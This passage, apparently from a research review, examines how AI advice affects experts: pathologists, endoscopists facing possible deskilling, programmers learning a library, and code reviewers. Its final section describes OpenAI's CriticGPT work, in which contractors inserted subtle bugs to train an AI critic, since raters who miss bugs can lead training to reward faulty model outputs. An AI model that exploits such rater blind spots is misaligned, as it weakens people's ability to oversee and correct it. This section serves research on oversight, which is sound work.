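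This happened equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. But the average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group, the difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 6, so it may be due to chance.

The evidence is firmer that the experts relied more on the AI when they were hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their reliance averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). Some of this increase may have been sensible, because time pressure made the experts' estimates worse but not the AI's. Experts with more years of practice relied on the AI less, as in the mammography experiments. Experts who had been more confident when working alone also relied on it less.

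The experiment had no second round without AI, which makes all these figures harder to interpret. Experts who ignored the AI would still give somewhat different estimates after two weeks, and some would cross the 25% line or move closer to the AI's figure by chance. Hurried estimates probably vary more, so the countdown could raise measured reliance even if the experts paid no more attention to the AI. A countdown on each image also differs from the pressure in a laboratory, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

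### Two experiments from 2020

Earlier experiments without a countdown had already shown that the effect of AI advice depends heavily on whether the AI is right. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020) asked 11 pathologists to tell apart the two most common types of primary liver cancer, which can determine whether a patient may have a transplant. Each pathologist judged 80 slides both with and without an AI that was right 84% of the time. They were right 89.8% of the time alone and 91.4% with the AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

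This small change was the net effect of two large, opposing ones. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 4.3, and wrong advice cut them to about a quarter. For a pathologist who would be right 90% of the time alone, wrong advice would lower that to about 69%. The pathologists seemed to depend on the AI most for the tumours that looked least like their tissue of origin. They diagnosed about 76% of these correctly when working alone, 95% when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong. The AI probably made its mistakes on the hardest of these tumours, so its advice may not explain the whole drop to 31%.

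Nine of the pathologists were specialists in digestive diseases, specialists in other fields or trainees, and as a group they improved significantly with the AI. The other two fitted none of these categories. They had been the most accurate group without the AI, with 155 correct diagnoses out of 160, but fell to 149 with it. Excluding these two makes the AI's benefit look more certain than it was.

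In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues (2020) studied Gleason grading, which rates how aggressive a prostate cancer looks from the pattern of its cells. Pathologists often disagree on these grades. Fourteen readers graded 100 biopsies alone and then, at least three months later, with an AI that coloured the suspected cancer by grade. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. Kappa is 0 if two sets of grades agree no more than expected by chance and 1 if they match perfectly.

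With AI assistance, the readers' median agreement with a panel of three specialists rose from 0.799 to 0.872, slightly above the AI's 0.854. Nine readers improved and five got slightly worse. None of the four readers who had outperformed the AI without assistance improved with its help. Agreement among the readers rose from 0.737 to 0.859. Every reader worked without AI first, so practice may explain part of the change. The results were similar in a later test on biopsies from another laboratory, where 11 of 12 readers improved.

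### Results for individual pathologists

A much larger experiment gives results for each pathologist. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists at one Chinese hospital diagnose 658 cases with and without an AI called PulmoFoundation, four weeks apart and in random order. The tasks included telling cancer from benign tissue and finding where a tumour had started. The AI was right 97.7% of the time.

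| Pathologist | Experience | Correct alone | Correct with AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P8 | Junior | 74.3% | 88.6% | +14.3 |
| P6 | Junior | 75.2% | 90.0% | +14.7 |
| P4 | Junior | 75.7% | 87.2% | +11.6 |
| P1 | Junior | 77.2% | 86.8% | +9.6 |
| P5 | Senior | 88.6% | 94.7% | +6.1 |
| P2 | Senior | 89.5% | 94.2% | +4.7 |
| P7 | Senior | 92.1% | 96.5% | +4.4 |
| P3 | Senior | 93.2% | 95.4% | +2.3 |

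All eight pathologists improved, and the less accurate ones generally improved more. Regression to the mean cannot explain a pattern this strong, because luck over 658 cases would typically move a score by less than 2 points. The weaker pathologists had more room to improve, but they did not clearly use the advice better. Each pathologist closed between 47% and 79% of the gap between their own accuracy and the AI's, and P7, a senior, closed the largest share.

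None of them matched the AI. When they had been wrong on their own and the AI was right, they reached the correct diagnosis 59% of the time. In *iSight* (2026), AI advice also made eight pathologists more accurate at interpreting stained proteins in tissue, but they remained less accurate than the AI alone.

The lung AI was wrong on only 15 cases, which the eight pathologists read a total of 120 times. In 34 of those readings, the pathologist had been right without the AI, but in 12 of the 34 (35%) they adopted its wrong prediction after seeing it. The overall harm was small because the AI was rarely wrong and because the pathologists had already been wrong on their own in the other 86 readings. Accuracy rose by 8.8 points where the AI was right (97.7% of cases) and fell by 6.7 points where it was wrong (2.3%), for a net gain of about 8.5 points. The pathologists were also faster with the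 AI, taking a median of 76 seconds per case instead of 95. A less accurate AI could do much more harm, especially if it made mistakes on cases that pathologists usually get right.

In 81 of the 86 readings, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong prediction. *When two wrongs don't make a right* (Rosbach et al., 2025) studies this situation as "false confirmation", in which a wrong AI output reinforces a person's wrong opinion. False confirmation does not lower measured accuracy, because the diagnosis was already wrong, but a reassured pathologist may be less likely to ask a colleague.

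Smaller studies also suggest that the benefit is uneven. In *An integrated system from microscopy to AI for real-time object detection*, AI help lowered a gynaecological pathology specialist's accuracy at judging cells from the womb lining from 80% to 75%. Two pathologists from other fields improved, from 70% to 75% and from 65% to 80%. The researchers call these results purely descriptive because the sample was so small. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports that eight pathologists using an AI to read frozen sections, which surgeons need during an operation, corrected errors in 8.7% of readings and made new ones in 2.1%.

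### Agreement and accuracy

Greater agreement is valuable in itself, because a patient's treatment should not depend on which pathologist reads the slide. But it can hide errors. Suppose 30% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. One pathologist estimates 20% and another 40%. An AI estimates 45%, and both pathologists move halfway toward it, to 32.5% and 42.5%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 10, and their average error falls from 10 points to 7.5, so by the usual measures the AI has helped. But the average of their two estimates, which was exactly right before, is now 7.5 points too high.

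Second opinions work because different people make different mistakes. When two pathologists disagree, they know that at least one of them is wrong and can look again. When they average their estimates, errors in opposite directions cancel. If both have taken the same AI's advice, they share the part of their error that comes from the AI, so averaging does not cancel it and comparing their answers does not reveal it.

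In a simple model, the harm from sharing one AI's advice grows with the number of readers. Suppose the AI and every reader make independent errors of the same typical size, and each reader gives equal weight to their own estimate and the AI's. If one unaided reader's expected squared error is 1, the expected squared error of the average of n unaided readers' estimates is 1/n. With the AI, it is 1/(4n) + 1/4. The 1/4 comes from the AI's error, which adding readers does not reduce.

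| Readers averaged | Error without AI | Error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

In this model the AI helps a single reader a great deal and a pair somewhat, but makes a group of four less accurate. Real pathologists share some errors even without AI, such as overestimating large cells, so extra unaided readers would help less than they do in the table.

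It is hard to tell from agreement figures alone whether readers have begun to share more errors. In the prostate study, agreement between readers rose by 0.12, while agreement with the specialists rose by only 0.07. Greater accuracy could explain the whole 0.12 increase, because when two readers both become more accurate, their agreement with each other tends to rise faster than either one's agreement with the truth. If kappa behaved like a correlation and the readers' errors were independent, a rise in agreement with the specialists from 0.799 to 0.872 would raise agreement between readers from 0.799² to 0.872², or by about 0.12.

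*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) had eight pathologists classify 115 throat biopsies as normal, mildly abnormal, severely abnormal or invasive cancer. AI advice raised the share of invasive cancers they recognised from 82.7% to 88.8%. In 312 readings of slides with cancer, misses fell from about 54 to 35. But 19 of the remaining 35 were on six slides, all of which the AI had also misclassified.

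A second opinion from another assisted pathologist would be least useful on those six slides, where pathologists missed the cancer in 40% of assisted readings, compared with about 6% on the other cancer slides. On four of the six, some pathologists had found the cancer when they worked alone. Several of the slides had crushed or awkwardly cut tissue and were probably difficult for everyone, so the AI was not the only reason the misses clustered there. The AI had marked its prediction as low-confidence on all six, but the less experienced pathologists followed it anyway. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for such cases.

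In the lung study, AI advice made second opinions only slightly worse, because the pathologists already shared most of the AI's errors. On the 15 cases the AI got wrong, they were wrong in 72% of readings without its advice and 78% with it.

Guo and colleagues propose that when their AI predicts malignancy with high confidence, one pathologist should sign off the diagnosis without a second pathologist's review. In a separate set of 271 frozen sections, this rule would have removed the second review from 83% of cases, including about two that were benign. If the remaining pathologist sees the AI's prediction before deciding, those benign cases have no independent check. A laboratory could keep an independent check by recording the pathologist's diagnosis before showing them the prediction, then sending every disagreement to a second pathologist, even if the first changes their mind.

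## Colonoscopy: what happens to skill when the AI is switched off

Working with an AI may also change how well experts perform without it. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in fewer of their unaided colonoscopies after the centres introduced an AI. A change in patients or working conditions could also explain the decline, and studies in Japan and Norway found no similar loss. The evidence that AI help can keep people from learning a new skill is stronger, but it comes from an experiment with programmers.

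### The adenoma detection rate

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects its lining. The endoscopist is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and can usually remove them on the spot. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which an endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

Patients whose endoscopists have higher detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination or to die of it. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) suggests that this is because the rate reflects how carefully and completely an endoscopist inspects the bowel.

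AI systems for colonoscopy mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. But many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) notes that no randomised trial has shown fewer cancers or deaths with AI. The ADR counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with several large ones, so a rise that comes from AI may protect patients less than an equal rise from more careful inspection.

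### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

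The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with unaided ones from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it.

| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
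| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (0.53 to 0.89).

The endoscopists found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy in both periods. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. The decline therefore seems to have been in finding less dangerous growths, but the numbers are so small that the detection rate for advanced adenomas could have fallen by almost half without showing up in the study.

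The size of the decline varied a great deal between centres. The published counts give these rates:

| Centre | Before | After, without AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Without Centre 3, the overall fall would be 4.5 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 9.5 to a rise of 0.6. The centres with the highest initial rates fell most, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. The five female endoscopists' combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women worked mainly at Centre 3, their larger fall and that centre's may be the same effect.

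Most endoscopists' rates fell, and only four rose. In GI & Hepatology News, Budzyń and Romańczyk cited this consistency as a sign of a real change in behaviour. In the same article, the gastroenterologist Rajiv Bhuta said his own rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset.

Bhuta's estimate is reasonable. For an endoscopist with 50 colonoscopies before and 40 after, the change in ADR has a standard error of about 9 points. Even if every endoscopist's true rate had fallen by exactly 6 points, about a quarter of them would appear to improve. The individual results therefore cannot show whether some endoscopists' true rates fell more than others'.

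### What else could explain the decline

Anything else that changed between the two periods could have lowered the ADR. The data rule out only some of the possibilities.

| Possible explanation | Relevant data | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' age or sex | Adjustment barely changed the odds ratio (0.70 to 0.69) | Mostly |
| Other differences between patients | Reason for the colonoscopy unknown for 37% | No |
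| Poorer bowel preparation | Adequate for 97% of patients in both periods | Yes |
| Different endoscopists | All worked in both periods, and the model allowed for differences between them | Mostly |
| Hurried examinations | No record of inspection times | No |
| Season or another trend | No centres without AI and no earlier winter for comparison | No |
| Less effort on days without AI | No measure of attention or visual search | No |
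| Loss of skill | No measure of skill apart from the ADR | No |

A change in patients is a particular concern because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These extra patients may have had a lower risk of adenomas in ways that age and sex do not capture. The endoscopists were not necessarily busier, because the diagnostic procedures may have replaced screening ones.

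The ADR with AI is some evidence that detection had fallen on all days, not only on those without AI. In a randomised trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same AI raised the ADR by about a fifth. If the endoscopists had become less careful only on days without AI, their ADR with AI should have risen from 28.4% to about 34%, but it was 25.3%. If something had lowered detection on all days, so that the rate without AI was 22.4%, a gain of a fifth would give about 27% with AI, much closer to the actual figure.

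This suggests that the decline affected days with AI too, unless the AI was much less useful at these centres than in the trial. A change in patients would have this effect. So would a real loss of skill, because an endoscopist using AI still has to expose the lining and decide which of the AI's marks to take seriously. Researchers would need to follow similar centres without AI over the same months to separate these explanations.

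### Critics and the authors' reply

Zhou is mainly concerned that the patients differed between the two periods in ways the analysis could not correct. She also notes that the paper does not make clear whether the later patients who had colonoscopies without AI were chosen at random. The missing inspection times matter because a faster examination can miss more adenomas. The overall unaided ADR of 25.7% was also well below the US target of 35%, so the findings may not apply to American endoscopists.

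In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that performance fell but argue that this is not a reason to abandon AI. They suggest that endoscopists may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. If so, other measures of quality should have improved, but the study did not record the relevant ones. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with it off.

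In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov raise the opposite concern, that the ADR may understate the harm. The study's ADR leaves out sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer and look quite different from ordinary adenomas.

In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and the other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the effect might be larger for serrated lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and say the field now needs high-quality trials to establish whether the effect is real.

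Some reports have been less cautious. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, writes that evidence suggests deskilling is starting to happen in medicine and other fields. She cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* reviewed the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning and identified only the Polish study as direct evidence of deskilling.

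### What deskilling would mean for earlier trials

A trial of AI in colonoscopy normally compares procedures done with AI to procedures done without it, and treats those without it as ordinary care. But the same endoscopists often perform both. If using AI makes them worse at working without it, the control group's ADR will be lower than if they had never used AI, and the trial will exaggerate the AI's benefit.

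The Polish figures show how this could happen. In the later period, the ADR with AI was about 3 points higher than without it, but about 3 points lower than before AI was introduced. A trial that began after the introduction would have recorded only the gain. In Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds*, Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says that endoscopists in earlier trials may have been affected in this way. Zhou replies that the idea is hard to support without checking each trial's design, including whether the control group's endoscopists had used AI.

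A large study of US veterans' hospitals avoids the problem by using separate hospitals as controls. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that 42 randomly selected facilities received an AI system and 97 others did not. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, so the changes differed by about 5 percentage points. Exposure to AI at work could not have lowered the rate at the control hospitals, which did not have the system.

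Deskilled control groups therefore cannot explain all of the benefit in earlier trials, but they could explain some of it, since 5 points is less than the 8 points in the meta-analysis. However, the veterans' study measured the effect of having the AI available, and if endoscopists did not always use it, the effect of using it would be larger. The study does not show what happened to the endoscopists' unaided skill.

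### The Japanese learning-curve study

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years after the centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without, after matching the two groups on patients' recorded characteristics.

The researchers used cumulative sum analysis, which keeps a running total of how far results are above or below an expected rate. A lasting change in performance changes the slope of the total. They analyzed high detectors, whose ADR had been at least 25% before the AI was introduced, separately from low detectors, whose ADR had been lower.

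Both high and low detectors improved in procedures with AI. In procedures without AI, the high detectors also improved, while the low detectors showed no significant change. In the Polish study, by contrast, the centres with the highest initial rates declined most. Regression to the mean would tend to lower the high detectors' rates, so it does not explain their improvement.

The study does not prove that AI preserves skill. Endoscopists may improve over three years through ordinary practice, and that improvement could hide some harm from AI. The study had no comparison group that never used AI, so it can't show how much they would have improved anyway. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the results, notes that the AI's developers were among the researchers. The editorial also says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists,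 but that study included only experienced ones.

More worryingly, the letter on AI and cancer detection points out that endoscopists in the Japanese study found significantly more large adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the AI may distract endoscopists by drawing their attention to trivial growths. But it would be surprising if experienced endoscopists using AI missed half of the invasive cancers. Another possible explanation is that patients with more serious disease were more likely to go to the rooms without AI. The study did not assign rooms at random, and matching can correct only for recorded differences.

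### The Norwegian follow-up

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after AI is taken away. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Seven had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more than 1,000. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more. Norway's quality registry uses this measure as a substitute for the ADR because it does not require laboratory results.

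| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after vs before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

AI helped the less experienced endoscopists while they used it but made no clear difference to the experienced ones. Neither group's unaided detection rate changed significantly after the AI was switched off. The less experienced group's unaided rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, almost entirely because of a change in who did the procedures, as some endoscopists with low rates performed only a few colonoscopies in the last phase. If each endoscopist had kept the same rate as before, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%.

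For the experienced group, the confidence interval excludes a decline as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but includes a fall of about 5 points. Three endoscopists in this group improved and three got worse, with changes ranging from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 13.4. None of these changes is clearly larger than chance would produce.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is removed. The experienced group's procedures in the last phase took place, on average, about four months after their procedures with AI, which would leave time for recovery.

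The two studies also measured different outcomes. The Polish decline seems to have been in less dangerous adenomas, many of which may have been under 5 mm and so would not have counted in the Norwegian study. Because the Norwegian study had no comparison group, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, especially among the less experienced endoscopists, whose procedures before and after AI were on average 17 months apart.

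### Losing a skill or searching less

A fall in unaided detection could mean that endoscopists can no longer recognise some growths, or that they still can but search less thoroughly. Endoscopists who have lost the skill would need practice to regain it, while those who have got used to waiting for the AI's marks might recover as soon as they tried to search thoroughly.

If the AI caused the decline in Poland at all, reduced search seems a more likely explanation than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that ordinary changes in skill are unlikely to explain their results, because such experienced endoscopists would not change much in a few months. For the same reason, the endoscopists are unlikely to have lost a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists may become less motivated and focused when they work without AI. They cite an experiment in which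 endoscopists' eyes moved less when they used AI, similar to the reduced search in mammography.

The lack of a lasting decline in Norway is consistent with this explanation, but also with AI never having affected unaided performance. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which endoscopists work with and without AI in a random order. If researchers also recorded inspection times and eye movements, they could tell whether endoscopists had looked at the growths they missed.

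### Never learning the skill

Trainees face a different risk, because they may never learn to find growths without help. An editorial that Calafiore describes warns that trainees could come to depend on AI, which would hide their lack of skill until it was taken away. The limited evidence from colonoscopy is more encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so differences in ability or teaching could explain the result.

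More experimental evidence comes from other kinds of learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises controlled experiments in which AI often improved people's immediate performance but left their later unaided performance the same or worse. The results depended heavily on how people used the AI.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers who regularly used Python. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that helps a program handle several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. All of them then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

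The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points (p = 0.01). Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports a slightly larger gap in its summary, with averages of 50% and 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster. Its average score was lower at every level of programming experience, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors.

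Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. Four of its 26 members did not finish the second task in time, but the group still scored higher.

The researchers watched screen recordings of the AI group and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
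|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

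The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the group without AI, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. Having the AI write code did not always prevent learning. The approach of the two highest scorers looked much like full delegation, except that they asked follow-up questions about the code.

These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the difference between the two main groups, because participants chose how to use the AI. People who ask about concepts may be more curious or learn faster, and might have scored above average without AI. To find out whether asking for explanations preserves learning, researchers would have to assign people to do it at random.

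The experiment also measured learning only once, immediately after a short task. Participants were asked to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged some to delegate more than they would when trying to learn. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents, which need even less involvement from the user to complete a task. They chose quiz questions about reading code and finding errors because people need these skills to check AI-written code. A programmer who relies on AI for unfamiliar work may therefore finish it without learning enough to notice the AI's mistakes.

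## Code review: AI comments, AI critics and where reviewers look

Programmers often see an AI's comments when they review each other's code. In an experiment with 29 developers, those who started from an AI's review concentrated on the lines it had flagged and found about the same share of planted faults as those who started without one. In a 2024 study by OpenAI, people working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The little evidence on whether senior reviewers gain more or less than junior ones shows no clear pattern.

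### What a code reviewer does

A programmer who wants to change shared software usually submits a pull request, which lists the added and removed lines. A second programmer reads it and comments on particular lines. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes the reviewer's role as deciding whether to accept the change as it is, edit it lightly or reject it.

A missed bug can crash the program, corrupt data or let an attacker in. A false alarm wastes the time of whoever checks it, and sometimes leads a programmer to change code that was right. If a comment has probability p of being right, it is worth making when:

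p × (cost of missing the bug) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose missing a bug would lead to five hours of extra work and a false alarm wastes fifteen minutes. A comment flagging the bug is then worth making if it has more than about a 5% chance of being right. For a confusing variable name that would waste fifteen minutes of someone's time, the threshold is 50%. This assumes that people read every comment with equal care, which they may stop doing if most are wrong.

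Code reviewers can check an AI's claims more easily than radiologists can, because they can read the line in question and often run it. But when the AI doesn't mention a bug, they have no claim to check.

### Starting from an AI's review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how an AI's review affects reviewers who start from it. The researchers recruited 28 professional developers and one former professional, who averaged 11.4 years of programming experience. The participants reviewed small Java or Python programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. The researchers had planted 48 faults across twelve versions of these programs. Some were logic errors, but many only made the code harder to maintain, like most issues that reviewers raise in practice.

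Each of the three conditions had 24 reviews. In the first, reviewers started without an existing review. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted fault. To see how people would use a much better tool, the researchers wrote this review themselves, had ChatGPT reword it and told participants it was AI-generated.

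| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the starting review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Starting issues that reviewers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults in the final review | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines with comments, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |
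| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The figures for planted faults are medians, and the rest are averages, except for the line counts. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance, but there was no sign that reviewers saved time in either AI condition. They had to read each comment and check it against the code, even when every comment was right.

ChatGPT's review made no detectable difference to the odds of finding a planted fault. But with so few reviews, the confidence interval runs from about half to twice the unaided odds. For a fault that unaided reviewers would find 50% of the time, that is a range of 33% to 66%. Tufano and colleagues warn that the experiment may have been too small.

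The extra issues in the AI-assisted reviews were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that ChatGPT found averaged 1.6. Agreement between the two raters was low (weighted kappa 0.315). ChatGPT missed some of the worst faults, including a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

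### Did the AI change where reviewers looked?

On average, assisted reviewers each commented on about as many lines as unaided ones. But their comments overlapped more, so together they covered 371 lines, compared with 484 for the unaided reviewers. In one Java program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places where only one of them had commented, while three reviewers given ChatGPT's comments raised three. Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers focused on the places the AI had pointed out and barely searched for faults it had missed.

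The planted faults alone do not prove this. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of them on average, so assisted reviewers who kept all of these and found half of the rest would have reached about 71%. They actually reached 50%, but the total would have stayed near that level without any change in how people searched if ChatGPT mainly caught faults that people would have caught anyway.

Some of the overlap between reviewers is also automatic, because everyone who reviewed a program with ChatGPT's help started from the same comments and kept most of them. The number of issues they added is a better test of whether the AI narrowed their search. Unaided reviewers reported 7.7 issues, about 5.7 of which were not planted. Reviewers who started from the complete review added 5.6 of their own, so a list of serious faults did not noticeably stop them from looking for more. Those who started from ChatGPT's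 longer review added only 4.7, but that review had probably listed some issues they would otherwise have raised themselves. The AI may therefore have narrowed their search less than the line counts suggest.

When two people review the same code change and start from the same AI comments, the second is less likely to notice what the first missed. The same is true of pathologists who see the same AI's advice.

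Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers finish their own review before seeing the AI's. In the Milan mammography experiment, an independent first reading did little to stop radiologists from following wrong advice. Code reviewers may benefit more, because their main risk is failing to search the rest of the program, and they would have searched it before the AI's comments appeared. Tufano and colleagues' experiment did not test this order, which would not save time.

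Reviewers with more programming experience were more confident but not detectably better at finding planted faults. Each additional year of experience was associated with 0.025 points more confidence, or half a point over twenty years. Tufano and colleagues do not report whether experience changed the effect of the AI's review.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI studied code review as part of the problem of training language models. Developers have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers like the highly rated ones. If the raters overlook bugs, the training can reward faulty code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors that raters might miss.

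They needed examples in which the errors were already known, so they paid contractors to create them:

1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written and inserted a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what the bug was.
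4. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

For each critique, CriticGPT's system generated 28 candidates and chose one using its predicted score plus a bonus for each passage the candidate criticised. Raising the bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more bugs but contained more false claims. OpenAI could therefore adjust the balance between missed bugs and false alarms without retraining the model.

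CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to their unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They acknowledge that some people could probably outperform the models.

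Raters preferred AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. These errors were less severe on average and easier for people to spot, since a person had already found each one.

### What the human-AI team added

The researchers also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a starting point and compared the resulting critiques with those written by contractors alone and by CriticGPT alone. A critique is comprehensive if it includes every clear and serious problem.

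| | Comprehensiveness | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | In between |

The contractors often deleted the AI's comments and less often added new ones, so they contributed mainly by filtering out false alarms. At the same rate of false claims, contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than CriticGPT did alone at any setting. However, adding a person to CriticGPT did not make its critiques more comprehensive when the rate of false claims was disregarded.

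Whether this counts as complementarity depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing a bug is far worse than a false alarm, an organisation gains little from fifty minutes of a contractor's time. But it is useful to have a person filter out false alarms if they would lead raters to mark down good answers. The person would add less if later critics invented fewer bugs, unless people also found problems that the critics missed.

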